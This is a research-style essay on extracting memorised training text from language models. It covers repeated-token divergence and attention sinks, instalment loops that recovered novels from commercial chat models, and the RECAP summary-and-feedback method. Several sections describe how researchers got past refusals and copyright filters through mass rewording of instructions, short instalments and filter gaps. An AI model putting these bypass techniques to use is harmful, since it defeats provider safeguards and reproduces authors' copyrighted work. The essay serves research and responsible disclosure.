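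*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the mechanism. Language models process text in layers. In each layer, a step called attention updates every token with information from itself and the tokens before it. Attention weights, which add up to 1, determine how much each of these contributes. In many models, the first token gets far more weight than its meaning could justify. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. It seems to help models write fluently, because weight that isn't needed elsewhere can go there without changing much.

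To create an attention sink, the model has to detect which token comes first. In Llama 2, the first attention layer mostly directs each token's attention weight to other tokens. The first token has none before it, so all its weight falls on itself, and the result contains information from that token alone. One or two neurons in an early layer respond to this by adding very large values to the token's internal representation, and later layers then give that token a great deal of attention.

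A long run of identical tokens produces nearly the same result. Suppose a ten-token instruction comes before 500 copies of "herring", each a single token. The last "herring" draws on the ten instruction tokens and all 500 copies, including itself. If all the weights were equal, the instruction would contribute 10/510, or about 2%. The other 98% would be the same information that a lone "herring" draws from itself, because a token's position in these models affects the weights but not the information that attention mixes together. The first layer therefore marks the last "herring" almost as if it were the first token of a text, and the same neurons respond. Yona and colleagues proved that the remaining difference shrinks towards zero as the repetitions increase, and they observed this in Llama 2 within 500 repetitions.

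To test whether those neurons were responsible, they set the neurons' output to zero and gave the model a long sequence of repeated tokens. The very large values dropped sharply, both for the repeated tokens and for the real first token. They got similar results with Llama 1, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B. The number of repetitions needed to create a false sink ranged from 450 in Llama 1 to 4,000 in Llama 3.

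Yona and colleagues propose a correction that keeps the real sink and prevents the false ones. It records the neuron's value for the second token, which is normally not a sink, and applies that value to every later token. In one example in the paper, the corrected model kept repeating "company" as instructed. Yona and colleagues also ran three corrected models on five standard benchmarks. Scores changed by −1.8 to +1.0 percentage points, which they called negligible. Llama 2's scores hardly changed overall, but Mistral's fell by 0.5 to 1.1 points on every benchmark.

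The experiments explain the large internal values better than they explain the drift. The evidence that the correction reduces drift is a few examples, with no count of how often the models drifted before and after. Even in Llama 2, some words did not create false sinks however often they were repeated.

Two papers from 2026 give the account mixed support. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) found that in Qwen3-4B and BLOOM, two other open models, every position in a run of identical tokens came to resemble a sink. But *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) found a strong sink at the start of repeated sequences in Llama models and almost none in Pythia-1B. Yet the slightly larger Pythia 1.4B had drifted in 85.3% of Nasr and colleagues' tests. This doesn't refute the account, because the two Pythia models differ, but drift may have more than one cause.

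### From drift to memorised text

None of this explains why a model that stops repeating "poem" then recites "The Raven". Yona and colleagues acknowledge they do not know how attention sinks lead to leaks of training data. Their own example of a leak is weak, because Pythia 12B began describing 3D printing in text that rephrased a page in its training data, with no exact match anywhere near 50 tokens long.

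Drift seldom leads to memorised text. All 12 open models that Nasr and colleagues tested drifted, but the two Pythia models then produced memorised text in less than 0.05% of cases and LLaMA 65B in less than 0.14%.

Models tend to copy more when they start from nothing, which fits the idea that repetition imitates the start of a new document. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* found that 17.7% of outputs from Comma, a model whose training data is public, contained a 50-token match with that data when there was no prompt, compared with 0.9% of its responses to generic requests. But if repetition fully returned a model to that state, leaks should also be common after drift in open models. Perhaps the imitation is only partial, or ChatGPT had simply memorised more. Nasr and colleagues speculated that OpenAI had trained it on the same data many times. They found that models trained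 for more passes through their data leaked a larger share of it, but OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained ChatGPT.

In *Retracing the Past*, Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that a model is about to output memorised text. They measured entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when one token is nearly certain. In a Llama 2 70B output that ended in Psalm 23, entropy rose sharply and stayed high for several tokens before the psalm began. They argue that a sustained rise like this is necessary for a leak but not sufficient.

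For repetition prompts, that claim rests on very few cases. Llama 2 70B drifted in response to 78% of their 500 prompts, but in their main results only one response (0.2%) contained an exact 50-token match. Their numerical comparison of entropy comes from other kinds of prompt. With random tokens as the prompt, average entropy was only slightly higher just before memorised text (6.64 bits) than at the start of outputs without any (6.10 bits). Prompts they designed to keep the model uncertain produced exact matches 22.2% of the time, so uncertainty probably plays some part.

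### OpenAI's response and tests on other models

The researchers told OpenAI about the problem on 30 August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. By the time the study appeared in November, OpenAI had begun to reject prompts that contained long runs of a single token. In December, 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’* reported that ChatGPT was flagging requests for endless repetition as violations of its terms of service. Neowin's *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation* reported a similar warning in its test, but noted that the terms did not explicitly forbid the request.

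*Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024) describes how security engineers at the file-storage company Dropbox found a form of repetition that the first filter did not catch. The engineers reported it to OpenAI on 24 January 2024. OpenAI confirmed the problem and had extended the filter by 29 January. It also set a time limit on very long responses.

Breitenbach and Wood report that the gap let them extract training data from both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their GPT-3.5 example closely followed the documentation of a software tool, but the four matching stretches they list are 11, 43, 21 and 37 tokens long, so none would pass the 50-token test. The prompt had also contained the tool's name. GPT-4 produced a passage from Genesis very close to one modern translation. When they asked it directly for every version of one of the verses, it did not give that wording. This weakly suggests that repetition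 recovered text a direct request had missed, although few texts have more copies on the web than the Bible. Nasr and colleagues report that their repetition prompts did not work on GPT-4.

The attack was slightly more successful on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The model drifted away from repeating the word in 44% of 3,750 attempts, but only 0.35% of the tokens in those outputs came from memorised text. The matches came from 23 documents and cost $113 to obtain, or nearly $5 per document.

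Ko and colleagues provide the most useful comparison with a simpler prompt. They gave each of six open models 500 repetition prompts and 500 five-token snippets from Wikipedia. The table gives the share of responses that contained an exact 50-token match with public training data.

| Model | Repetition | Wikipedia snippets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 1 65B | 0.0% | 7.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.2% | 8.6% |
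| OLMo 7B | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 Instruct 70B | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On the first three models, which have no chat training, repetition did far worse than giving the model a few words to continue. On the three chat models, neither method recovered much training data. Repetition's large advantage on ChatGPT in 2023 therefore seems to have been specific to that model, or at least to a small group of OpenAI's models from that period.

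Nasr and colleagues say their method no longer works, but the wider problem of divergence remains. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) made Gemini 2.5 Flash drift away from the repeated word, while GPT-5-mini kept repeating it, but did not check whether any of the output was training data. Those two appear to be the newest chat models in any published test of the effect. The 2026 papers on attention sinks examined older open models and did not look for leaks, so it is unknown whether a chat model released in 2026 would still output memorised text this way.

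## Continuing a book in short instalments

In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to recover whole novels from four commercial chat models. They gave each model the opening words of a book and, if it continued correctly, repeatedly asked it to go on. With the first Harry Potter novel, they obtained 95.8% of the text from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 and 4.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Unlike a repetition prompt, this method let the researchers choose which text to target. It also required only a sentence or two of original text, whereas the newspaper study supplied original text before every answer. But Claude and GPT-4.1 continued the text only after the researchers had tried many altered versions of the instruction, and most other combinations of book and model yielded 10% or less.

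### An opening test, then a loop

The researchers split the first sentence or two of a book into two parts. They gave the model the first part, told it to continue exactly as the original does, and held back the second part to check the reply. The reply could run to 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words). To pass, it had to contain an unbroken run of words covering at least 60% of the second part. If that part were 20 words long, the reply would need at least 12 consecutive words from it.

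The researchers used this test only to check whether the model would comply with the request and had some familiarity with the text. They did not count a pass as extraction, because the first line of a famous novel appears all over the web. In early trials, they had found that continuing was pointless when the match was below 60%.

Gemini and Grok complied with the plain instruction. Claude and GPT-4.1 did not, so a program submitted up to 10,000 altered versions of it per book, stopping when a reply passed. For the Harry Potter novel, this took 258 versions with Claude and 5,179 with GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 usually needed far more attempts than Claude, though the two needed similar numbers for *The Hobbit* (24 and 23).

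After a model passed, the researchers sent it short requests to continue. They capped each reply at 250 tokens for Claude, 500 for Grok and GPT-4.1, and 2,000 for Gemini. They supplied no more of the book, so each model was continuing its own output, including any mistakes. They stopped when the model refused, wrote a phrase such as "THE END", or had received a fixed number of requests. Server errors also ended some Grok runs early. The researchers then joined the replies into one document and compared it with a copy of the novel from Books3.

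### Scoring a book-length output

An exact-match test would fail an entire novel over one missing comma. The researchers instead defined a score called near-verbatim recall:

near-verbatim recall = m / |B|

Here |B| is the number of words in the book, and m is the number of words that the model reproduced in long, nearly exact blocks.

To find m, a program removes superficial differences between the two texts, such as capitalisation and style of quotation mark. It finds the longest run of words that the texts share, then searches the text on either side of that run in the same way until there are no more matches. The resulting blocks appear in the same order in both texts. Small differences break a copied passage into several blocks, so the program merges blocks that are close together and discards those that are still short. It does this twice, with different limits.

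| Round | Largest gap between merged blocks | Largest difference between the gap in the book and the gap in the output | Shortest block kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 2 words | 1 word | 20 words |
| Two | 10 words | 3 words | 100 words |

Suppose "The Harbour Clock" is 1,000 words long and a model's version shares six runs of words with it. The rest of the model's version is new text.

| Run | Position in the story | Exact words | After round one | After round two |
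| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1–60 | 60 | A + B: 149 | A + B + C: 293 |
| B | 62–150 | 89 | in A + B | in A + B + C |
| C | 157–300 | 144 | 144 | in A + B + C |
| D | 601–680 | 80 | 80 | discarded |
| E | 685–699 | 15 | discarded | – |
| F | 704–783 | 80 | 80 | discarded |

Only one word separates A from B, so round one joins them. Between B and C the story has six words where the model wrote five, a gap small enough for round two to join C as well. The joined block contains 60 + 89 + 144 = 293 exactly matching words. The words in the gaps do not count, even where they are nearly right. No other block remains, so m is 293 and the score is 293/1,000, or 29.3%.

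The model actually reproduced 468 of the story's words in these six runs. D, E and F together contain 175 exact words in a stretch of 183, which is plainly copying, but they add nothing to the score. The four-word gaps around E are too wide for round one to merge it with D or F, and E is too short to be kept on its own. Removing it leaves a 23-word gap between D and F, which is too wide for round two to merge them, and neither reaches 100 words.

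Ahmed and colleagues accepted such losses because they would rather miss some real extraction than count accidental matches. The score can also miss a chapter that the model produces out of order, since the matching blocks must follow the book's sequence. It counts a repeated passage only once.

The limits could in theory also overcount. Round one would join single matching words separated by two wrong ones, so a long chain of scattered coincidences could pass. The researchers tried an additional check on how much the wording in the gaps differed, and it made no real difference. Some of the failed runs are also reassuring. Grok wrote more than 26,000 words when asked to continue Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, and no block qualified.

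### From a long match to the training data

The researchers didn't have the training data, so they had to infer from the length of the matches whether a text was in it. A hundred words is about 130 or 140 tokens, more than twice the 50 that Cooper describes as the field's minimum, and many of the blocks were thousands of words long.

Prompt leakage is a much smaller problem here than in the newspaper study. The researchers supplied part of the book's opening. Their later prompts mentioned no characters or events and only asked the model to continue, so everything else in the conversation came from the model.

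As with the newspaper articles, a match does not show which copy the model learned from. In the main experiments, everything that GPT-4.1 reproduced came from the first chapter of a book, the part most likely to be available as a free sample. The researchers therefore claimed only that the passages they extracted were in the training data, except in the case of four books that Claude reproduced almost in full.

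The negative control was *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel by Gareth Brown published digitally on 31 July 2025, after the training cut-off of all four models. Every model failed the opening test, even after thousands of altered instructions to Claude and GPT-4.1. This is a sensible check on the first phase, but because of these failures the loop never ran on an unseen book, and the score was never tested on a long output from one. The long failed runs on older books, such as Grok's on *Beloved*, partly make up for this.

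### Thirteen books, four models

The longest block from the Harry Potter novel was 9,070 words for Gemini, 6,658 for Claude, 6,337 for Grok and 821 for GPT-4.1. The longest passage the repetition prompt had extracted from ChatGPT was about 4,000 characters, or perhaps 700 words.

The study's detailed word counts give slightly lower scores for this novel than the published ones, at 92.3% for Claude, 74.0% for Gemini, 69.0% for Grok and 3.9% for GPT-4.1. The reference copy probably explains most of the difference. Cooper and colleagues note that the Books3 file ends with the first chapter of the sequel. Leaving out about 3,000 words would raise the scores for Claude, Gemini and GPT-4.1 to the published figures, though Grok's would be 71.7%.

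The researchers tried 13 older books, 11 of them still in copyright in the United States. All four models failed the opening test for one of them, Courtney Milan's *The Duchess War*. The table omits that book and the Harry Potter novel above, and gives scores for the other 11, calculated from the study's word counts.

| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 | GPT-4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
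| *The Great Gatsby* | 97.5% | 9.4% | 14.8% | loop not run |
| *1984* | 95.5% | 5.9% | 9.6% | 3.6% |
| *Frankenstein* | 94.3% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| *The Hobbit* | 70.2% | 5.2% | 7.2% | 2.0% |
| *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* | 35.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 32.6% | 1.0% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| *The Catcher in the Rye* | 10.1% | 1.0% | 3.5% | 0.7% |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 5.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
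| *Beloved* | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | failed opening test |
| *Catch-22* | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | failed opening test |

The loop ran for 45 combinations of book and model, including those with the first Harry Potter novel, and 34 scored 10% or less. Of the 33 combinations that didn't involve Claude, only three scored above 10%. These scores are probably higher than an average novel would give, because the researchers mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorised heavily.

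A low percentage can still be a lot of text. GPT-4.1's 4.0% of the Harry Potter novel is about 3,200 words, and Grok's 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, a far longer book, is about 3,700.

However, an output with a high extraction percentage can still contain a lot of text that was not matched to the book. Claude's version of *The Great Gatsby* had over 5,000 unmatched words, including long repeats of passages Claude had already produced. For *The Hobbit*, which is 95,000 words long, Claude wrote 167,000 words, of which about 67,000 counted as extracted. A reader without the original would have had trouble telling which sentences were Tolkien's.

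Much of the unmatched text borrowed from the books in other ways. After the opening of *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 wrote, in its own words, a fight in the snow between Ser Waymar and the Others, the right characters in roughly the right scene. The score rightly excludes such imitation because it isn't extraction, but it may matter in copyright law, which covers more than verbatim copying.

### The cost of many small requests

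The loop for the Harry Potter novel cost $119.97 with Claude, $8.16 with Grok, $2.44 with Gemini and $1.37 with GPT-4.1. Claude's run was expensive because it took 480 requests, and the model had to process the conversation so far with each one. It processed about 29 million tokens to generate 118,000. Replies four times as long would have cut the tokens processed to about a quarter.

Grok's cost of $8.16 looks too low and may cover only part of the run. The study lists 52 requests and about 24,500 output tokens for that run, enough for some 18,000 words, but it also counts nearly 57,000 extracted words.

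The $2.44 figure for Gemini excludes the cost of finding settings that worked. The researchers varied the reply length and two settings that discourage repetition, and the score changed considerably. They reported the best combination for the first Harry Potter novel and used it for every other book. All the Gemini runs on that novel cost $171.26 in total. Ranking the models by score is unsafe because of this tuning and because the settings differed between models, and the researchers explicitly decline to do so.

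Cooper and colleagues write that "there are easier and more effective ways to pirate a book", and this is true of even the cheapest of these runs.

### How much the instalments helped

The opening test was a direct request, and Gemini and Grok complied. But their replies were limited to 1,000 tokens, less than 1% of the Harry Potter novel. The researchers recovered nearly all of the text by asking for more. They never asked for the whole book in a single reply, so it is unknown how far these models would have continued without further requests.

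Some evidence suggests that short instalments also prevented refusals. In early trials with Claude, replies of up to 1,000 tokens could trigger a refusal. After the researchers cut the limit to 250, Claude did not refuse again in any experiment. This is closer to a test of splitting than the newspaper study, in which the amount of text requested never varied. But the researchers did not report how often Claude had refused before the change, and Claude was already responding to an altered instruction. With Gemini, they tried limits of 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 tokens and recovered the most text with 2,000, so the shortest instalments are not always the best.

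Gemini was also less compliant than its reply to the opening test suggests. In early trials, the service stopped returning text after a number of requests and cited a safeguard against reciting copyrighted material. The researchers made these stops less frequent by changing the wording of the request and a setting. Gemini can fairly be described as "not jailbroken" in the first phase, but the later results depended on getting around a safeguard.

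Liu and colleagues say the same model refuses to produce long verbatim excerpts when a user asks for them directly. The two accounts are compatible if Gemini refused requests for a long passage but continued the text when given a short opening. The distinction also matters legally, because Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect courts to treat a model as containing a copy of a book only if the book is straightforward to extract.

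GPT-4.1 always refused eventually, and with the Harry Potter novel it stopped at the end of the first chapter. The researchers then restarted from the first sentence of each chapter and retried refused requests, which the model sometimes fulfilled minutes later. This recovered more text, so the model had memorised passages that the original loop never reached, but it also required supplying more of the real book.

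The researchers also informally tried the ChatGPT web application a few times. They recovered the first four chapters of *The Great Gatsby*, which they could not do reliably through the API used in the main experiments. The published scores may therefore understate what ordinary users could have obtained, although one book is weak evidence.

### A whole novel from six tokens

The idea of letting a model continue from its own output came from Cooper and colleagues, who had earlier regenerated the same Harry Potter novel from Llama 3.1 70B. They used the version without chat training, so they had no refusals to overcome and could control how the model picked its tokens.

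Most of their study measured memorisation without generating whole books. They ran the prefix-suffix test on 200 books and 14 open models, starting a new test about every ten characters. A book's coverage is the share of its text that falls inside suffixes the model had at least a 0.1% chance of producing exactly.

Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of the Harry Potter novel was about 96%. Coverage was still 43% at a much stricter threshold of 50%, which requires the model to produce the exact passage at least half the time. Most of the 200 books had less than 2% coverage even at the lenient threshold. Coverage of *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta, stayed below 0.4% with every model.

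The test keeps feeding the model the book's true text, so high coverage does not mean that a user could print the book. To check whether a user could, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B only "Mr. and Mrs. D", which is six tokens. The model added 50 tokens at a time. Once the text reached 3,000 tokens, the program dropped the oldest part at each step, so the opening words soon disappeared and the model was working entirely from text it had written.

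The program used beam search, a decoding method that follows several possible continuations at once (here, eight) and keeps the most probable at the end. If the most likely next token leads away from the book, a better continuation may still be among the other seven. Beam search involves no random choice, so the same settings give the same output each time. The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so the researchers had the program insert the next chapter's heading.

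The result was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, scoring 0.992 on a scale where 1 means the two texts are identical. Most differences were in spacing, capitals and similar details, though the model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph. This score has no minimum block length, so it is not directly comparable with Claude's 95.8%. Still, Claude came surprisingly close to this result for a chat model on which the researchers could not use beam search.

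The same study suggests why a model can continue a book from its own output. Extraction improves with more preceding text, sometimes greatly. For *Beloved*, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage rose from about 12.5% with 50 tokens of true text to nearly 80% with 800. In the loop, the model's earlier replies serve as this preceding text, and they help as long as they are accurate. After a serious mistake, they no longer match the book and stop helping. This fits most of Ahmed and colleagues' runs, which reproduced part of the first chapter and then drifted into invention.

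A low score from the loop is also weak evidence that a model has memorised little. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but the researchers could extract little of one stretch of roughly 45,000 characters, however much preceding text they supplied. A loop that began on page one would have to get through that stretch to reach the memorised chapters after it. Testing from many starting points avoids this problem but requires a copy of the book.

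Cooper and colleagues call the Harry Potter result extreme and unrepresentative of most books they tested. Results also varied widely between models of similar size. Coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* was about 49% for Llama 3.1 70B, 6% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% for DeepSeek's 67B model.

### Disclosure and newer models

Ahmed and colleagues informed the four companies on 9 September 2025 and gave them 90 days before publishing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By 29 November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat application. The procedure still worked on some of the systems when the 90 days ended on 9 December. The study appeared in January 2026.

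Newer models have since replaced all four. Their developers may have changed the training data, the alignment or the filters, so the 2025 scores may not apply to them. *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) tested whether adding a special layer to a finished model makes books harder to extract. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the layer cut the number of extractable sequences from *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets* from 383 to 16, while an ordinary extra layer cut it to 129. For *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire*, the special layer cut the number from 262 to 126, hardly better than the ordinary layer's 129. These figures come from calculated probabilities, and do not show whether a current commercial chat model would continue a novel on request.

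## Rebuilding passages from summaries and correction hints

The instalment loop breaks down once a model's output drifts away from the book. RECAP (Duarte and colleagues, October 2025) avoids this by treating every scene as a separate task. The researchers give the model a summary of the scene and its first sentence, and the model tries to reproduce the original passage. A second model compares this attempt with the original and writes hints for another try. On 15 copyrighted books, the average score for matching text rose from 0.088 with a plain request to continue a passage to 0.460 with the full method. This is the clearest measured comparison of a decomposition prompt with a direct request, because both were tested on the same books and models and scored the same way. But the summaries and hints are based on the original text, so some of the increase may come from information in the prompts.

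### How the method works

A language model first divides each chapter into consecutive scenes, usually two to ten, called events. For each event, it lists the characters and summarises the action in bullet points, in the original order and without quotations. It also copies the exact first and last sentences. Events in the copyrighted books average about 600 tokens, or 450 words. The first Harry Potter novel has 161 events.

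The tested model receives the chapter title, the list of characters, the summary and the first sentence. Another model sorts its replies into refusals and attempts. After a refusal, the researchers reword the request to try to overcome it. After an attempt, GPT-4.1 compares the reply with the book and lists invented events, missing material and mistakes. Its instructions forbid it to quote the book or supply the correct version. The tested model then tries again with this list, for up to five rounds or until the score stops improving.

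In one example, the model reconstructed the scene in Jules Verne's *Around the World in Eighty Days* where the detective Fix meets the servant Passepartout on the quay at Suez. Its first attempt reproduced the beginning and end almost word for word but skipped most of the conversation in between. The hints identified two omissions, an exchange about "location and continent" and thoughts about Passepartout's short stay in Paris. The second attempt restored both, including the times of day and the names of two railway stations, none of which the hints had mentioned. The score rose from 0.47 to 0.93.

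For the full experiment, Duarte and colleagues built a benchmark called EchoTrace. It contains 15 copyrighted bestsellers, 15 public-domain classics, five novels published in 2025 and 20 well-known machine learning papers. They ran it on Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, an open model from China, and then on four smaller models.

### What the score measures

The score is called ROUGE-L. It is based on the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, whether or not other words come between them. Some versions also lower the score for surplus words, including the one that Liu and colleagues use. The scores in the Verne example fit the simpler recall version:

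ROUGE-L = L / |R|

L is the number of words in the longest common subsequence, and |R| is the number in the reference passage. For the first attempt at the Suez scene, L is 111 and |R| is 236, which gives 0.47.

Suppose a model that has never seen "The Harbour Clock" receives a summary in which a harbour clock stops at midday and stays unwound until the herring return. It writes, "The clock in the harbour stopped at midday, and nobody wound it until the herring returned." The original sentence is "The harbour clock stopped at noon, and nobody in Carrow wound it again until the herring came back." Eleven of its 18 words appear in the model's version in the same order: the, clock, stopped, at, and, nobody, wound, it, until, the, herring. The score is 11/18, or 0.61, even though no more than three words in a row match.

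A model that had memorised the story might write "The harbour clock stopped at noon, and nobody in Carrow wound" and stop. This output would also score 0.61, but for copying 11 consecutive words. A moderate score can therefore mean that a model has copied part of a passage or retold all of it in similar words.

The score also depends on length. A perfect copy of the first 100 words of a 450-word scene scores only 0.22, while a model that writes a full-length scene will match many common words by chance. The score includes the opening sentence, even though the prompt supplied it. In the Suez scene, that sentence accounts for 29 of the 111 matching words. Without it, the two attempts would have scored 0.40 and 0.92.

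### Four methods on the same books

The simplest method compared is prefix probing, which gives the model some of the book's text and asks it to continue. The next method uses the summaries, an approach the researchers took from earlier work on "dynamic soft prompting". They then added the reworded requests, and finally the feedback. The table shows the average scores on the copyrighted books. The smaller models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-4.1 Nano and Qwen3 32B.

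| Method | Four large models | Four smaller models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prefix request | 0.088 | 0.111 |
| Summary and first sentence | 0.258 | 0.242 |
| The same, with refused requests reworded | 0.366 | 0.265 |
| Full method, with feedback | 0.460 | 0.296 |

For the large models, the summaries account for a little under half of the total increase, the rewording for 29% and the feedback for 25%. These shares vary greatly between models.

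| Books and method | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copyrighted, prefix request | 0.027 | 0.139 | 0.179 | 0.008 |
| Copyrighted, full method | 0.212 | about 0.54 | 0.468 | 0.624 |
| Public domain, prefix request | 0.042 | 0.164 | 0.275 | 0.051 |
| Public domain, summary | 0.119 | 0.632 | 0.534 | 0.288 |
| Public domain, refusals reworded | 0.192 | 0.684 | 0.568 | 0.592 |
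| Public domain, full method | 0.255 | 0.760 | 0.652 | 0.819 |

All four methods target the same scenes, so the comparison measures the effect of summaries, rewording and hints, but not the effect of dividing a book into scenes.

Adding the summaries changed three things at once: the prompt now contained names and events from the passage, it indicated how far the scene should run, and the researchers had worded it to make refusals less likely. Claude had refused 96.2% of the prefix requests and Gemini 85.2%, so their scores would have been close to zero however much they had memorised.

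GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 refused fewer than 3% of the prefix requests but still scored poorly on them. Their continuations may have been short or diverged from the book after a few lines. A summary would help with either problem by describing what comes next. It would also raise the score of a model that had memorised nothing, as in the harbour example.

The smaller models' results suggest how large that second effect could be. Summaries raised their average score on the copyrighted books by 0.131, not far short of the 0.170 for the large models, even though the smaller models closely reproduced far fewer passages. Much of their increase probably came from retelling the summaries in suitable prose. Such retelling cannot explain all of the large models' gains, because on the public-domain books summaries raised DeepSeek-V3's score by 0.468, while the smaller models gained only 0.110 on average.

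The effect of rewording the request is easier to interpret, because the new request contained the same summary and first sentence and so revealed no more of the book. The researchers used it only after a refusal. On the public-domain books, Claude's score rose from 0.288 to 0.592, while GPT-4.1, which seldom refused, gained only 0.034. Claude could evidently have reproduced much more than its first replies suggested. Using the reworded request for every scene of one book produced worse results than saving it for refusals, so the rewording helped by getting the model to answer at all, rather than by making its answers more accurate.

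The rewording overcame more than three-quarters of refusals in every model, but Gemini's scores stayed low. Duarte and colleagues suspect that an output filter was blocking the text.

The comparison has no step that combines prefix requests with the rewording, so it does not show how much of Claude's improvement required summaries. For some books, very little of it may have, since the instalment experiments recovered nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel from the same model without summaries. Those experiments also show how much the wording of a direct request matters, since Gemini 2.5 Pro continued novels on a plain instruction there but refused most of the prefix requests here.

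### Counting passages that nearly match

Duarte and colleagues also used a stricter measure. They divided the longer outputs into passages of 40 tokens, or about 30 words, and counted those that differed from the book in at most five tokens. The model's version of the harbour sentence would not count. Every model reproduced hundreds of passages exactly.

Forty tokens is shorter than the usual 50, and allowing five differences in 40 (12.5%) is slightly looser than the 10% limit in other studies. But at least 35 of the 40 tokens still have to match, which is very hard to achieve by retelling a summary, so this count is much better evidence of memorisation than ROUGE-L.

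On the first Harry Potter novel, the full method recovered about 3,000 passages from Claude, compared with 75 for the best baseline. Those passages total about 120,000 tokens, slightly more than a novel of about 80,000 words normally contains. Either Claude reproduced nearly the whole book, which would agree with the instalment experiments, or the count includes some text more than once.

The 40-fold difference is weak evidence of how much the feedback helps. Duarte and colleagues treat summaries without rewording as the best earlier method, so the 75 passages probably come from that step. Claude refused many of those requests, so if the passages do come from that step, the comparison mostly measures the effect of persuading it to answer.

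RECAP recovered over 2,000 passages of the same novel from GPT-4.1, whereas the instalment loop had recovered about 3,200 words, or roughly 100 such passages, before the model refused to continue. RECAP started again at each scene, so one refusal or mistake could not end the whole run. This required giving the model 161 sentences from the book and a detailed outline of the rest, so the two results do not measure the same ability. Even with this help, RECAP recovered fewer than 100 passages from GPT-4.1 Mini.

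Popularity also matters. Copyrighted books with higher sales tended to have higher scores, though the number of passages varied widely even among bestsellers. The researchers also tested GPT-4.1 on five obscure public-domain books, and it reproduced far less of these. Each had fewer than 500 downloads a month from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, compared with over 250,000 for *Frankenstein*.

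### How much the hints added

On the public-domain books, feedback raised Claude's score by 0.227 and the other three models' scores by 0.063 to 0.084. For GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, feedback added more than the rewording had.

The effect was more uneven than an average shows. The researchers looked at DeepSeek-V3's results on all the older books, leaving out scenes that had already scored 0.95 or more. Almost half of the remaining scenes did not improve. Among those that did, nearly all the progress came in the first round, and fewer than 20% of the scenes benefited from further rounds. GPT-4.1 and Gemini followed the same pattern, but Claude also improved measurably in the second round.

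The Suez scene suggests why one round is often enough. The model could already reproduce the passage but had skipped part of the conversation, and the hints prompted it to return to the missing part. If the model has not memorised a scene, more hints cannot recover its wording.

The researchers tried to save money by predicting which scenes would improve. Their best filter reduced the average score from 0.53 to 0.44, because some scenes with very poor first attempts improved dramatically after one round of hints. A bad first answer is therefore weak evidence that the model has not memorised the passage. Running the full method on the first Harry Potter novel with DeepSeek-V3 still cost only about $2.00, compared with $0.87 for summaries alone and $0.07 for prefix requests.

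Feedback also gives the model another attempt, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the hints' content. To test that effect, the researchers could have sent a general instruction to be more complete and accurate, or hints written for a different scene. If scores had risen just as much, the specific corrections would not have mattered. Repeating the same prompt would have been a poor control, because the researchers had set the temperature to zero and most replies would have come back unchanged.

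With Claude, the feedback step may also include some refusals. In a check of 180 scenes from *The Hobbit*, the sorting model misclassified six of Claude's refusals as genuine attempts. In one, Claude said it would paraphrase the scene to avoid reproducing copyrighted text. Such replies entered the feedback step without any rewording, so some of Claude's later improvement could come from abandoning a deliberate paraphrase, though six refusals in 180 scenes are too few to explain most of the gain.

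### Whether the prompts supplied the answers

The main objection to RECAP is that every summary and hint comes from a model that has just read the passage. The instructions for both forbid quotation, but some of the passage's wording can still appear. The published summary for the opening of *A Christmas Carol* mentions the "dead as door-nail" simile, which is very close to Dickens's phrase. Cooper raises a similar objection to work on a fine-tuned model, where a plot summary can supply a passage's distinctive words without sharing five consecutive words with it.

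Hints create a further problem because they are based on the model's mistakes. Over several rounds, a model could use them to rule out wrong guesses and move closer to the original without having memorised it. When the researchers compared feedback models, hints from GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini raised scores more than hints from the smaller Nano. They attribute this to longer and more effective feedback. Longer hints could have raised scores by helping the model find memorised text or by revealing more of the original.

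As a control, Duarte and colleagues ran the full method, with summaries, first sentences and hints, on the five novels from 2025, including *Atmosphere* and *My Friends*. All five came out after the tested models' training cut-offs. No model produced more than one qualifying passage from any of them.

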